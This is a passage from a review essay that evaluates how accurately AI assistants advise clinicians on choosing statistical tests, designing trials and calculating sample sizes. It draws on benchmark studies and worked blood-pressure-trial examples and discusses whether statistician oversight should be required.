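| Grambow and colleagues | Write code, explain methods, draft possible approaches | Someone with the relevant expertise evaluates the output |
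| Marcon and colleagues | Outline analyses, test a design for weaknesses | Biostatisticians help protect the study's validity and interpret its results |

Dobler and colleagues published all their chats, so readers can judge the mistakes for themselves. This matters because statisticians have a professional interest in concluding that studies need statisticians. More recently, Burgess, Woolf and Mason (2026), in *Context‐Stratified Mendelian Randomization*, used ChatGPT to write the first draft of a paper on a new method in genetic epidemiology. They judged the draft's plan for testing the method on simulated data "inadequate and substandard" and designed their own, but a researcher without their training might have kept it.

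### The Stanford demonstration

At a Stanford symposium in December 2024, the biostatistician Manisha Desai showed the results of having ChatGPT write a statistical analysis plan, the document that fixes how a study's data will be analysed. *Key takeaways from Stanford's symposium on AI for Data Science* (Desai, Auerbach and colleagues, 2025) reports that the plan contained critical errors, including mishandled multiple comparisons and an inappropriate outcome measure.

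Multiple comparisons cause the same problem as repeated attempts at an analysis, even if the researcher planned them all in good faith. Suppose the blood pressure trial tests five independent outcomes, such as systolic pressure, kidney function and sleep quality, each at the 5% level. If the new drug is no better than the standard one on any of them, the trial still has a 23% chance of finding a "significant" difference on at least one. The planners can avoid this by naming one primary outcome. Alternatively, they can test each of the five at 1%, which keeps the overall risk just under 5% but makes real differences harder to detect, so the trial needs more patients.

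An inappropriate outcome measure does not answer the study's question. In the blood pressure trial, a single reading an hour after the first tablet would not show whether the drug controls pressure over six months. Recruiting more patients or using a better test would only make the estimate of the drug's short-term effect more precise.

A clinician might well catch the second error, because she knows what matters in her patients, but she is less likely to catch the first. Five sensible outcomes, each with a sensible test, can look thorough, and the problem appears only when someone considers them together.

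The symposium report doesn't name the study or the outcome, so readers cannot tell how obvious the errors were. It describes one demonstration with a model that is now old, which gives little indication of how often such errors occur. It is also not independent of the Duke and Stanford survey, since Desai is an author of both papers. Desai and colleagues did not reject the plan entirely. They thought ChatGPT could offer a start for people to refine, which is useful advice for a team that has someone able to do so.

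### The reply from the access side

Requiring a statistician to check an assistant's advice does little for a researcher who cannot find a statistician. *Developing excellence in biostatistics leadership, training and science in Africa* (2020) describes the pool of biostatisticians in sub-Saharan Africa as too small to meet the needs of research there. The shortage will not end quickly, since African respondents to a survey reported in *Towards an African-led model for strengthening capacity in medical statistics and epidemiology* (2026) described a lack of mentors, formal training and jobs. Ethics committees and regulators, which might catch a bad design, also have too few statisticians, according to research reviewed in *Factors influencing the statistical planning, design, conduct, analysis and reporting of trials*.

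The effect of the rule depends on what a researcher does when she cannot comply. She might postpone the study until she finds a statistician, which would probably improve it. She might abandon it, which would be a loss if the study was sound but would spare patients a trial too poorly designed to be informative. Or she might guess the sample size herself or use the assistant without disclosing it. If she hides her use of the assistant, the rule has made things worse, because readers of the protocol would not know what to check.

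Auslander's version is easier to follow, because a researcher can check the assistant's suggestion against a textbook on her own. But the comparison group in the PowerGPT trial could use textbooks and still named the right test in only 74% of tasks. Someone who often picks the wrong test with a textbook may also reject an assistant's good advice after checking it against one.

Critics can answer that a shortage of statisticians is a reason to train and pay more of them. *Training the next generation of clinical trial biostatisticians* (2025) calls the absence of statistical input a significant contributor to poor-quality research. Supporters of access to AI assistants can cite the same finding, because the researchers without that input are the ones they want to help. The critics' case is stronger where statistical help goes unused, as it apparently did at the office hours in Davis, because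 a rule there might send people to a statistician who has time for them.

### The points in dispute

Much of this disagreement comes down to four questions of fact.

The case against leaving the decision to an assistant depends partly on how accurate its advice is for the studies clinicians actually plan, which they may describe incompletely. A supervisor would have little to add if the assistant were right about as often as a good statistician. But if it does well mainly on clearly specified scenarios, the PowerGPT results make it look safer than it is.

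The argument for supervision also assumes that non-statisticians mostly cannot detect wrong advice. Supporters of access can accept this and still prefer the assistant to a guess, but their case would be much stronger if users rejected wrong answers more often than right ones.

The two sides also disagree about the consequences. An assistant could make fewer errors than an unaided clinician and still do more damage if its errors affected the decisions that are hardest to correct, such as the choice of outcome and the sample size.

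Finally, the argument depends on whether a check on the assistant's work requires a statistician. If software, a checklist or a trained colleague could reliably catch the serious errors, clinicians could use the assistant and still have the competent check that critics want. Otherwise, every safeguard would be limited by the shortage of statisticians that led clinicians to use the assistant.

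## How accurate is the advice on choosing a test?

Assistants now do very well on textbook questions about which test to use. Their accuracy falls when a question leaves out something important about the study or when the data do not meet a test's assumptions. Either can easily happen when clinicians ask about their own studies.

### Textbook questions

Early results were poor. Ordak (2023) put 40 questions about allergy research to ChatGPT-3.5 and found that it fully answered only about half (*ChatGPT's Skills in Statistical Analysis Using the Example of Allergology*). The model handled some general points well, such as warning against using twenty predictors in a study of 100 patients. Many of its errors came from overlooking how an outcome was measured or how few patients there were.

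Ordak also asked ChatGPT one question three times. Fifty asthma patients had rated their cough as weak, moderate or strong on five occasions, and the question was which test would show whether it had changed. A suitable choice is the Friedman test, which ranks each patient's own ratings. ChatGPT first recommended a repeated-measures analysis of variance, which treats the ratings as evenly spaced numbers. The second time, it suggested a chi-square test and then McNemar's test, which compares only two yes-or-no measurements. The third time, it went back to the chi-square test, which would treat five ratings from one patient as if they came from five people.

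The marking was strict in places. Ordak counted one test as wrong partly because the groups differed in size, but unequal group sizes alone do not rule out an ordinary comparison of means.

By 2024 the scores were higher. In a pilot study with 27 case vignettes, *Evaluating the Accuracy and Explanatory Quality of Large Language Models*, Shukla, Pandey and colleagues (2025) found that assistants picked the expected test more than 75% of the time and that more than 95% of their answers were generally acceptable. The second figure is higher because a question can have more than one defensible answer.

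*Are Large Language Models Good Statisticians?* (Zhu, Du and colleagues, 2024) set a harder task, in which models had to pick the relevant columns of a dataset and name every suitable test and no others. GPT-4o got 44% of the answers completely right when given the question and a description of the data, and 65% when also given a worked example and notes on when each test applies. It usually identified the kind of question correctly but often chose tests whose conditions the data did not meet.

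Six postgraduates tried a sample of the same questions. The three without a statistics background got 18% right unaided and 34% with reference notes, while the three statistics students got 23% and 53%. The groups are tiny, but the results suggest that the task was hard for people too, and that a non-statistician working alone would have done worse than GPT-4o.

On 21 August 2025, Shukla and colleagues then gave 20 scenarios to the free versions of ChatGPT, Claude, DeepSeek, Gemini, Grok and Le Chat, and every assistant named the right test every time. A perfect score on 20 scenarios is still compatible with a true accuracy as low as about 83%. But the result is consistent with the PowerGPT trial, where users worked from similarly complete descriptions and chose the right test in 95% of all tasks.

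The experts who prepared the scenarios tried to avoid ambiguity, and included enough information in each for the model to work out the type of outcome, the groups and the sample size. A clinician who can supply all of this information has already done much of the work of choosing a test.

The assistants' explanations were less reliable than their choices. The raters gave them 4.66 out of 5 for identifying the assumptions of the t-test, but 3.00 for those of ordered logistic regression, which handles outcomes such as weak, moderate and strong. A user could therefore be told the right test without learning what she needs to check before using it.

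### Forty published studies

Paolella and Tadinada (2026), in *Evaluating the Accuracy of Large Language Models in Selecting Appropriate Statistical Tests*, based their questions on 40 published health papers instead of invented scenarios. They put the aim of each paper into a standard question that began "What type of statistical test would you run to". They counted an answer as correct if it matched the paper's method or was equivalent to it.

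| Type of study (10 of each) | ChatGPT | Gemini | Copilot | Grok |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Randomised trials | 8 | 8 | 10 | 10 |
| Cohort studies, which follow people over time | 8 | 9 | 9 | 9 |
| Case-control studies, which compare people with and without a disease | 8 | 10 | 9 | 9 |
| Systematic reviews, which combine earlier studies | 6 | 5 | 6 | 6 |
| **Total out of 40** | **30** | **32** | **34** | **34** |

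The totals do not support a ranking of the assistants. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 60% to 86% for a score of 30 out of 40, and from about 71% to 93% for 34. A paired comparison would be more sensitive, because all four assistants answered the same questions, but even that could not show that one is better than another. The clearest difference between ChatGPT and Grok would be if Grok got everything right that ChatGPT did, plus four more. If the two were equally good, all four disagreements would still favor the same assistant one time in eight.

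The weakness on systematic reviews is clearer, since all four assistants did worst on them. They often suggested a general regression model where the paper had used a random-effects model, which allows the true effect to vary between studies. In other cases the paper had used an index of how much a new marker improves risk predictions, a choice that would be hard for anyone to infer from a one-sentence aim.

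Flaws in Paolella and Tadinada's study make its percentages uncertain. They ran each prompt (the text typed into the assistant) only once, so they could not detect the kind of inconsistency that Ordak found. One person scored the answers, although a senior reviewer checked the first set.

The study also treats the published method as correct, a limitation that Paolella and Tadinada acknowledge. Ordak cites a survey in which only 39% of accepted papers on COVID-19 met the requirements of statistical validity. If a paper used the wrong test, an assistant lost a point for recommending a better test and gained a point for making the same mistake.

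The assistants may also have had access to some of the answers. Paolella and Tadinada put the same questions to Google and Bing, which often returned links to the correct article or to guides for choosing a test. An assistant that had searched the web or been trained on the article could have repeated the published method without working it out.

Google and Bing both scored zero out of 40 only because the marking required a direct recommendation, so their scores are weak evidence of how well a clinician would do with a search engine.

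It is also unclear which models the study tested. Paolella and Tadinada report submitting the prompts "between 2025 and early 2026" to ChatGPT-5.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Grok 4.3, along with an unspecified version of Copilot. The three named models appear to be newer than that:

- According to Google Cloud's *Gemini 3.5 Flash* page, Google released that model on 19 May 2026.
- da Silva, Schwingel and colleagues (2026), in *Gender-Attributed Persona Prompts and the Diagnostic Accuracy*, date the release of GPT-5.5 to April 2026.
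- Rowe (2026), in *Grok 4.3 Review*, reports that a test version of Grok 4.3 appeared on 17 April 2026 for subscribers paying $300 a month, whereas Paolella and Tadinada list the free version.

The paper came out on 29 June 2026. Either the tests ran later than reported or some answers came from older models, so the results are weak evidence about any particular model version.

### The wording of the question

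A short prompt like the standard question that Paolella and Tadinada used can also leave out details needed to choose the right test. For the blood pressure trial, the question would be something like "What type of statistical test would you run to find out whether the new drug lowers blood pressure more than the standard one?" A t-test suits a single final reading from each patient, but not monthly readings or the variant in which each nurse works in only one arm, and the question would be worded the same way in all three cases.

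*ChatGPT for Univariate Statistics* (Ruta, 2025) measured the effect of adding detail, using GPT-4 and the hospital records of 2,740 patients who had had both a stroke and a heart attack. A biostatistician chose eight research questions, each with one expected test, and ChatGPT attempted each question ten times at three levels of detail.

| Prompt | Content | Right test | Right final values |
|---|---|---|---|
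| Basic | The question, the variables and their types, with instructions to choose a test, check its assumptions and run it | 47.5% | 32.5% |
| Intermediate | The same, plus how to clean the data and how to check the assumptions | 85.0% | 81.3% |
| Advanced | The same, plus the recommended test | 92.5% | 92.5% |

The advanced prompt already named the test, so its 92.5% result does not measure how well ChatGPT chooses one. ChatGPT still used a different test in five of the 80 attempts. Comparing the basic and intermediate prompts is more informative. The share of right tests rose from 47.5% with the basic prompt to 85.0% with the intermediate one.

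Non-statisticians are the least able to write the better prompts. To tell the assistant how to check whether readings follow a bell curve, a user must know that this can matter. Even the basic prompt lists the type of each variable and asks for a check of the assumptions, which is more than many clinicians would think to include. Ruta recommends using at least the intermediate prompt and intends the paper for readers who could write that prompt themselves.

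The size of the improvement is less certain. With the basic prompt, ChatGPT never chose the expected t-test for comparing men's and women's hospital charges, while with the intermediate prompt it always did. A few very expensive patients usually skew hospital charges, so a test based on ranks might also have been defensible. The added instructions may have led ChatGPT to the answer Ruta expected as well as helping it avoid mistakes.

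Even when ChatGPT chose the right test, it could get the wrong result. On one question, it chose the chi-square test in all ten basic attempts but got the final values wrong every time. The Python function it used applies a small-sample correction by default, and ChatGPT left this on even though the sample was large. A clinician might not notice the error, because the test was correct and the number looked plausible.

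Ruta's scoring also counted an attempt as wrong if ChatGPT asked for more information, although that response could have helped a real user. A statistician who received the basic prompt would probably have asked several questions before recommending anything.

### Tests on real data

*StatABench* (Zhu, Ding and colleagues, 2026) tested models that could examine the data and run the analysis, using 404 statistics questions from many fields and a set of statistical functions to call. GPT-5.1 got 68.6% right and Claude Sonnet 4.5 got 66.3%. Choosing the wrong function was a typical error. The researchers had rewritten questions that two older models could answer, so these scores probably understate performance on ordinary questions.

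The software around a model also had a large effect on accuracy. On the 198 questions that required an analysis, DeepSeek-V3's score rose from 54% to 85% when the researchers changed the program that organises its steps. Two products built on the same model could therefore give advice of very different quality, and most users would not know why.

*Fisher-R1* (Miao, Mu and colleagues, 2026) introduces a more demanding test, P-Bench, with 425 tasks from medicine, biology and economics. Each task supplies a research question, a description of the study and a dataset. The model must choose a method itself, run it in R and report a conclusion with a p-value, the probability of a result at least as extreme as the one observed if there is no real effect.

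One task comes from a randomised trial of telephone therapy for depression among older people living alone in India. The dataset contains 3,009 observations from 1,113 people. The reference analysis is a mixed-effects model, which suits repeated measurements.

Miao and colleagues classed a task as hard if its method needs careful specification and checking of assumptions, as Cox regression does, or if they had planted a problem in the data. They ran GPT-5.4 three times on each task and averaged the results:

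| GPT-5.4 on P-Bench | 203 easy tasks | 222 hard tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Right conclusion | 92.9% | 58.3% |
| Right conclusion and a p-value close to the reference | 64.7% | 30.5% |

On hard tasks, GPT-5.4 reached the right conclusion only slightly more often than random guessing, which would be right about half the time because the only options are "significant" and "not significant".

The second row helps show how many of the right conclusions came from a similar analysis. To compare p-values, Miao and colleagues convert each one to a number of standard errors (1.96 for a p-value of 0.05) and accept a gap of less than 0.5. If the reference p-value is 0.03, for example, anything from about 0.008 to 0.05 counts as close, and an answer outside that range differs by more than rounding.

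However, this rule can be too strict when both p-values are tiny. It would treat one in ten billion and one in a trillion as different, although no researcher would interpret them differently. An answer could also fail because it used a different but defensible method. When Miao and colleagues doubled the permitted gap, the scores rose to 72.6% on easy tasks and 38.4% on hard ones, still far below the share of correct conclusions.

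Ordak and Ruta both advise researchers to ask the question several times, but doing so would not have exposed most of GPT-5.4's wrong conclusions on the hard tasks. On 32% of these tasks, it failed to reach the right conclusion in any of its three runs. Those tasks account for about three-quarters of all its failures on the hard set. A user who took agreement between runs as a sign of reliability would have trusted many wrong answers.

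### A model that notices the problem and carries on

Miao and colleagues describe one failure in detail. The task was to test whether the number of mutations in a tumour is related to its purity, the share of cancer cells in the sample. A few tumours had extreme values. GPT-5.4 identified these outliers but still used linear regression, which fits a straight line through all the points, and reported a highly significant relationship. Spearman's test, which uses ranks, found no significant relationship.

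An invented dataset shows how this can happen. Suppose six tumours have 2, 3, 4, 5, 6 and 200 mutations, and their purities are 50%, 60%, 40%, 55%, 45% and 95%. The first five show no clear pattern. The sixth is so far from the others that it largely determines the slope of the line, and linear regression gives a p-value of 0.007. Spearman's test replaces each value with its rank, so 200 counts only as the highest of six, and the p-value is about 0.66.

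A statistician would also ask whether the 200 was a typing error. GPT-5.4 had detected the warning signs but handled them wrongly. Its code ran without errors and its conclusion was fluently written, so a non-statistician had little reason to suspect a mistake.

A smaller model that Miao and colleagues trained for hypothesis testing also failed mostly through errors of judgement. They attributed 78 of its 213 failures on P-Bench to a badly specified analysis, including 29 that used the wrong method, and 65 to mishandled data problems. They found no case in which only the p-value was wrong.

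P-Bench tests the analysis of finished datasets, so its results apply only partly to advice given before a study begins. Someone planning a study can't check for outliers yet, though the protocol can state how the team will handle any that appear. But the planner already knows whether patients will share a nurse or return for several visits. P-Bench includes problems of this kind, and an assistant that ignores shared nurses or repeat visits when analyzing data may well ignore them in a plan.

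### Choosing a design for a cancer trial

Tang, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested advice on study design directly in *TrialDesignBench*. They collected 617 records of early cancer trials, most of which aimed to find a suitable dose of a drug. These trials give increasing doses to small groups of patients, and a design method sets the rule for choosing the next dose. In the traditional "3+3" method, doctors treat three patients at a time and raise the dose if there are few severe side effects. A newer method, BOIN, compares the observed rate of severe side effects with limits set in advance.

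Tang and colleagues derived a recommended design for each trial from a decision tree based on current methods, and experts reviewed the results. They used these designs as the answer key instead of the trials' original designs because the US Food and Drug Administration has since changed what it expects of such trials. This avoids the main problem with the answer key that Paolella and Tadinada used, but it makes the scores depend on one group's view of good design.

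Ying Yuan, a co-author, also helped develop BOIN, which is the recommended method for 59% of the trials in the answer key. The scoring reduces the effect of any bias towards BOIN, because models also got credit for recommending another method from the same class, such as 3+3.

Tang and colleagues gave five models increasing amounts of information about each trial. The basic version included the disease, treatment, trial phase and aims. The next added details from the protocol, such as the treatment schedule and the definition of a severe side effect. Further versions added the decision tree, design factors that the protocols did not state outright, or both.

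| Information supplied | Balanced accuracy, average of five models | Ordinary accuracy, average of five models | Ordinary accuracy, Claude Opus 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic information | 0.225 | 43.6% | 24.8% |
| Basic information and protocol details | 0.307 | 61.4% | 59.8% |
| The same, plus design factors | 0.531 | 80.6% | 90.7% |
| Protocol details and decision tree, without design factors | 0.547 | 71.5% | 83.8% |
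| Protocol details, design factors and decision tree | 0.728 | 86.8% | 95.5% |

Balanced accuracy is the average of the success rates for each class of design. Suppose 90 of 100 trials need a standard method and the other 10 need a special one. A model that always recommends the standard method has an ordinary accuracy of 90%, but its balanced accuracy is 50%, the average of 100% and 0%.

One class covers 425 of the 617 trials, so a model that always recommended that class would match the key on at least 69% of them. The five models did worse than that on average when given basic information, and also when protocol details were added.

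Balanced accuracy gives too much weight to rare classes in this dataset. Two of the classes contain only one trial each, and each of those trials counts as much as all 425 in the largest class. A model's answer on one of them can therefore move its score by roughly 0.15. This makes the exact values uncertain, but ordinary accuracy also rose with more information, and adding the design factors to the protocol details improved both measures for all five models.

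The highest score, 0.728, came from a condition in which the models received the same tree and factors that had produced the answer key. They only had to follow instructions, so the score does not show how well they would design a trial by themselves, and their mistakes are more surprising.

### The questions a statistician would ask

The most troublesome factor was whether side effects might appear too late to guide the next dose. Suppose doctors must watch each patient for 28 days and a new patient joins every seven. Four patients will have joined by the time the first finishes. An ordinary method works if the protocol requires doctors to wait until then before raising the dose, but if they may raise it earlier, the trial needs a method that can use incomplete follow-up. Where the protocol did not specify whether doctors had to wait, Tang and colleagues chose such a method if the observation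 period was at least four times the interval between patients.

A statistician would therefore ask how long each patient needs to be observed, how quickly patients will join and whether the dose can rise before the observation period ends. The clinician can probably answer all three but, as with the nurses in the blood pressure trial, she may not realise that they matter.

Models also made mistakes about whether a trial needed to find the dose of one drug or two. When researchers add a new drug to a standard treatment at a known dose, they may only need to find the right dose of the new drug. Some models instead recommended a combination design, which is used to find the doses of both. When a trial did need a combination design, the models identified this only 20% to 45% of the time, even with the decision tree.

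The people preparing the answer key also found this distinction difficult. When experts rechecked the 51 trials initially labelled as needing a combination design, they relabelled 31 as needing single-drug designs.

Early cancer trials are specialised, and few non-statisticians would plan one alone, so the figures should not be read as error rates for a typical clinical study. But the effect of missing information is similar to what Ruta found with much simpler tests.

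None of these studies tested the strongest assistants available in December 2026. Ordak's results came from ChatGPT-3.5 and Ruta's from GPT-4. The perfect scores came from the free assistants available in August 2025, and P-Bench used GPT-5.4. Newer models will probably do better on P-Bench, since accuracy on clearly described questions rose from about half to nearly perfect in two years.

Missing information is a separate problem. Claude Opus 5, the newest model in TrialDesignBench, had the lowest ordinary accuracy of the five models when given basic information and the highest when given all the information. A more capable model can make better use of the facts, but the clinician still has to supply details such as how quickly the clinic will recruit patients, either unprompted or in answer to the assistant's questions. None of these tests gave an assistant credit for asking for missing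 information.

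## How accurate is the advice on sample size?

Assistants usually come close to the right sample size when a question states every input and needs only a simple formula, but they can be far off when the formula is harder. Even a correct calculation gives the wrong number of patients if the inputs are wrong, and clinicians often have to guess some of them.

### Twenty-four textbook problems

In *ChatGPT's performance in sample size estimation*, Sebo and Wang (2025) tested two versions of ChatGPT on 24 problems, 14 from a textbook and 10 from a teaching website. The problems covered basic tasks such as estimating a proportion, comparing two means or testing a correlation. Sebo and Wang reworded the problems to make them less likely to match text in the models' training data, and a statistician recalculated every reference answer. Both versions attempted each problem twice, in separate chats.

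| Results on 24 problems | ChatGPT-4.0, first round | ChatGPT-4.0, second round | ChatGPT-4o, first round | ChatGPT-4o, second round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average size of error | 4.1% | 5.1% | 3.1% | 2.8% |
| Exactly right | 4 | 5 | 10 | 9 |
| Less than 5% off, including exact answers | 16 | 17 | 18 | 19 |
| More than 10% off | 4 | 6 | 3 | 2 |
| Too small | 16 | 15 | 10 | 9 |
| Too large | 4 | 4 | 4 | 6 |

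The largest error, 26.3%, came from a problem about the correlation between breathing rate and body fat. The correct sample size was 19 people. ChatGPT-4.0 gave 17 in the first round and 24 in the second, while ChatGPT-4o gave 19 both times. Someone who asked ChatGPT-4.0 only once would not have known its answer could change.

Most answers were the same in both rounds, but some of these were wrong. A study of vaccine uptake before and after a campaign needed 47 people, but ChatGPT-4.0 gave 40 both times and ChatGPT-4o gave 44 both times.

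Wrong answers were more often too small than too large, and samples that are too small reduce a study's power. Sebo and Wang's suggestion that ChatGPT may have learned from texts that mostly report large effects is unlikely to explain much here, because the problems already stated the effect size. Six of ChatGPT-4.0's 16 low answers in the first round were only trivially low, short by one person or by one per group. The gap between 91 and 92 patients in the blood pressure trial was just as small, and at least some of these six errors probably have a similar cause.

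Other shortfalls were larger. One study needed 47 people per group for a Mann–Whitney test, and ChatGPT gave 42 in three of its four attempts. Planners usually recruit more people for this test than for a t-test, and ChatGPT may have left out the extra people. Sebo and Wang saved only the final numbers, so nobody can check how ChatGPT reached them.

Every prompt contained all the information needed to work out the formula, which made the problems easier than those in a clinician's own study. Three of the 24 also used rules of thumb, such as ten people per predictor, which require little more than multiplication. Sebo and Wang tested the two models in January and April 2025, so both are now old, and current assistants probably calculate better.

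Earlier models did much worse. In *ChatGPT for sample-size calculation in sports medicine and exercise sciences* (2023), Methnani, Latiri and colleagues gave ChatGPT the inputs from four published studies, and it got one sample size right. It used the wrong formula for a survey, and when the researchers reused one prompt, it gave a completely different number. Dergaa, Dergaa and colleagues report in their review, *Generative artificial intelligence and large language models in sports medicine* (2026), that it also ignored the expected dropout stated in the prompt. They write that the test covered both GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, although the abstract of the original study leaves GPT-4 for future research. Sebo and Wang also describe a second early test, in which GPT-3.5 failed a sample size question three times and GPT-4 solved it only on the third attempt, after the testers had given it the formula.

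### A wrong formula in working code

An assistant that runs code can still use the wrong formula. Dobler and colleagues asked ChatGPT, using GPT-4o in its data analysis mode, to plan a trial of a new drug for advanced pancreatic cancer. Their prompt specified a median survival of 12 months with standard treatment and 18 months with the new drug. It also specified 80% power, a two-sided 5% significance level, equal groups, two years of follow-up and 15% dropout. The statistical program Stata calculated a total of 334 patients. ChatGPT's total was between 78 and 88 in nine of ten chats, and 665 in the other.

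The size of a survival trial depends mainly on how many deaths it observes. If the new drug extends median survival from 12 to 18 months, and the risk of death stays constant over time, patients taking it die at two-thirds the rate of the others. This ratio, 0.667, is called the hazard ratio. Schoenfeld's formula then gives:

**Deaths needed = (1.96 + 0.84)² ÷ (p₁ × p₂ × (ln 0.667)²)**

Here p₁ and p₂ are the shares of patients in the two groups. Each is 0.5, so their product is 0.25. The formula gives 191 as the number of deaths needed. About 68% of the patients would die within two years, so the trial needs about 282 patients. Allowing for dropout raises this to 332, which is close to Stata's 334.

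In nine chats, ChatGPT left out p₁ × p₂, which reduced the required number of deaths from 191 to 48 and the total to about 84 patients. In the tenth, it included p₁ × p₂ but treated 191 as the number of deaths needed in each group, which doubled the total. With 84 patients, the trial would have about 29% power.

Dobler and colleagues recommend running several chats and comparing the results. Here, as on P-Bench, agreement would have been misleading, because nine chats gave nearly the same wrong answer and the one outlier was wrong too. The written explanations were also unreliable, sometimes giving intermediate results that differed from those in the program ChatGPT had run.

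All ten chats gave much closer totals, between 311 and 350, after the statisticians asked ChatGPT to check the number of deaths and whether it had accounted for the group shares. But the request pointed directly to the mistake. A clinician who didn't know the formula could only have asked whether the answer was right, and Dobler and colleagues did not test that question.

They also ran two newer models three times each. OpenAI's o3 gave 84, 84 and 333, while o4-mini gave 334, 334 and 81. These models have since been superseded too, and six runs are too few to estimate an error rate, but the runs do show that a newer model can still omit the same term. A statistical engine would avoid this particular error, which may partly explain why PowerGPT users did so well.

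### Wrong inputs in the blood pressure trial

For a simple comparison of two means, wrong inputs are usually more dangerous than bad arithmetic. The table shows what happens to the blood pressure trial if the new drug really lowers systolic pressure by 5 mmHg more than the standard one. The standard deviation is 12 mmHg unless stated otherwise.

| What goes wrong | Patients per group with a final reading | Power to detect 5 mmHg |
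|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 91 | 80% |
| The assistant's number is 15% too small | 77 | 73% |
| The planners enrol 91 per group and 15% drop out | 77 | 73% |
| The standard deviation is really 15 | 91 | 61% |
| The planners randomise clinics but ignore clustering in the sample size | 91 | 52% |
| The assistant suggests a target difference of 8 mmHg | 36 | 42% |

Only the second row contains a calculation error, which is about as large as the worst underestimate that Sebo and Wang found. It lowers power by 7 percentage points. An overly optimistic target difference lowers it by 38 points. Checking the number with another calculator would not reveal this problem, because the formula does give a sample size of 36 for a difference of 8 mmHg.

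Some of the uncertainty is unavoidable. If the standard deviation could plausibly be from 10 to 15 mmHg, and the target difference from 4 to 6, the formula gives between 44 and 221 patients per group. For this reason, Cook and colleagues recommend repeating the calculation with different values of the main inputs. An assistant can do this in seconds, though a user may not think to ask.

Dropout is simple to handle once somebody mentions it. To end up with 91 patients per group after 15% dropout, the team should enrol 108 per group (91 / 0.85 = 107.1, rounded up). The common shortcut of adding 15% to 91 gives 105, which leaves about 89 after dropout. That is a small error compared with ignoring dropout.

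Randomising clinics has a much larger effect. Suppose each clinic has 20 patients and gives them all the same drug, with an intracluster correlation of 0.05. Clustering then multiplies the required sample size by 1 + 19 × 0.05 = 1.95, from 91 to 178 per group, or nine clinics in each arm. A team that recruits only 91 per group will have about five clinics in each arm and a power of about 52%. With so few clinics, the true power would be even lower. If the team also ignores clustering in the analysis, the false-positive rate rises from 5% to about 16%.

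A low intracluster correlation can look negligible to someone who has not seen the formula. Human planners overlook it too. For example, *Optimizing diabetes self-care in patients with limited health literacy* describes a cluster design with six health centres but mentions no allowance for clustering in its sample size.

A non-inferiority trial aims to show that a new treatment is not worse than the standard one by more than a chosen margin, the largest disadvantage the planners would accept. They may accept some disadvantage because the new treatment is cheaper, for example, or has fewer side effects. If the two blood pressure drugs are really equally good and the margin is 3 mmHg, the trial needs 251 patients per group. If a clinician asks how many patients she needs "to show the new drug is as good", the assistant may instead give her 91 per group, the number needed to detect a 5 mmHg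 difference.

Researchers must choose the margin themselves because the sample size formula cannot supply it. *Pedagogical Efficacy of LLM-Generated Synthetic Data Versus Real-World Clinical Records*, a trial of teaching cases, set it at half a point on a ten-question test. With a standard deviation of 1.5 points, this required 142 participants per group. The investigators explained how they chose this margin, but acknowledged that nobody had validated it as the smallest difference that matters in education. A margin of one point would have required 36 per group.

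Tests of how well assistants calculate sample sizes for cluster or non-inferiority trials are hard to find. The closest evidence on how they handle missing inputs is the cancer trial benchmark by Tang and colleagues, which tested the choice of design rather than the sample size.

### When the user has no target difference

A clinician who has never planned a trial may know the outcome, the groups and perhaps the standard deviation, but not what target difference to enter. An assistant can ask her what difference would matter, look for earlier trials or fill in a value itself. In the experiment by Martius and colleagues, ChatGPT often filled in a standardised effect of 0.5, and PowerGPT also suggests assumptions when the user has none.

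The value 0.5 comes from the psychologist Jacob Cohen, who proposed 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8 standard deviations as small, medium and large effects. *The Meaningfulness of Effect Sizes in Psychological Research* explains that Cohen regarded these labels as relative to the field and the research method, and recommended judging effects against previous studies. The fixed values were a shortcut. Cohen meant a medium effect to be one a careful observer could see with the naked eye, but that standard doesn't measure whether patients would benefit.

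Like ChatGPT here, people often assume a medium effect. *A comparative analysis of large language models*, which tested chatbots on questions about mouth cancer, did so because there were no directly comparable studies.

In the blood pressure trial, a medium effect is half the standard deviation of 12 mmHg, or 6 mmHg, and the formula gives 63 patients per group. If the true difference is 5 mmHg, power is about 65%. If the clinics measure blood pressure carelessly and the standard deviation rises to 16 mmHg, the trial should need more patients to detect the same benefit, but the formula still gives 63 because a medium effect is now 8 mmHg. The noisier measurements have raised the target difference, although nobody decided that smaller benefits no longer matter.

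Choosing a standard effect size therefore amounts to choosing a standard sample size, as the statistics company GraphPad notes in its manual. GraphPad gives 65 per group for a medium effect, slightly different from 63 because of rounding and the formula used. At the usual significance level and power, the number is the same whether the outcome is blood pressure, pain or length of hospital stay. The assistant has used no information about the outcome, even though it appears to have calculated a sample size for this particular study.

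In *Some Practical Guidelines for Effective Sample Size Determination*, Lenth (2001) lists specifying how large an effect would be important as one of the hurdles in planning a study, and warns against shortcuts. In another commentary, he describes regular emails asking how many subjects a study needs to detect a "medium" difference. Such questions, which Lenth calls "all too easy" to answer, are even easier to answer with an AI assistant.

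The convention is even less suitable for yes-or-no outcomes. Cook and colleagues note that a medium effect corresponds to an odds ratio of about 2.48, although no widely accepted cut-offs exist for such outcomes. If half the patients on the standard drug get below 140 mmHg, an odds ratio of 2.48 means 71% of those on the new drug would. Few planners would expect such a large improvement from a new blood pressure drug if they saw it as a percentage.

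A medium effect size of 0.5 is not a cautious default, because many real effects are smaller. According to *How big a sample do I need?*, most effective educational and therapeutic interventions seldom have effects above 0.3 or 0.4. A trial with 63 people per group has a power of about 61% if the true effect is 0.4 and 39% if it is 0.3. Reaching 80% power would take 98 people per group for an effect of 0.4 and 175 for an effect of 0.3. These figures may not apply to drugs, whose effects vary widely.

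### Guesses, norms and important differences

*Sample size calculations* defends conventional sample sizes. It argues that planners are often so unsure of the treatment effect, the standard deviation and the appropriate power that the formula gives only an illusion of precision. When good data are lacking, it favours basing the sample size on norms from large numbers of earlier studies of the same type. Its example is a study of whether home blood pressure monitoring improves control of hypertension.

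This is a fair criticism of exact-looking answers based on guesses, but it does not justify a default medium effect of 0.5, because typical effects in earlier hypertension trials contain information about hypertension. They can still mislead if those trials were too small, and they do not show what the planned trial could detect. An assistant that found the earlier trials and reported their sizes and results would be more useful than one that supplied the default.

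*Should treatment effects be estimated in pilot and feasibility studies?* distinguishes the effect a trial may find from the smallest effect that would matter. A pilot study might suggest that a treatment lowers blood pressure by 8 mmHg, but a smaller fall could still be worth having, and a trial planned to detect a fall of 8 mmHg would often miss the smaller one. Pilot studies are also usually too small to show what difference is realistic.

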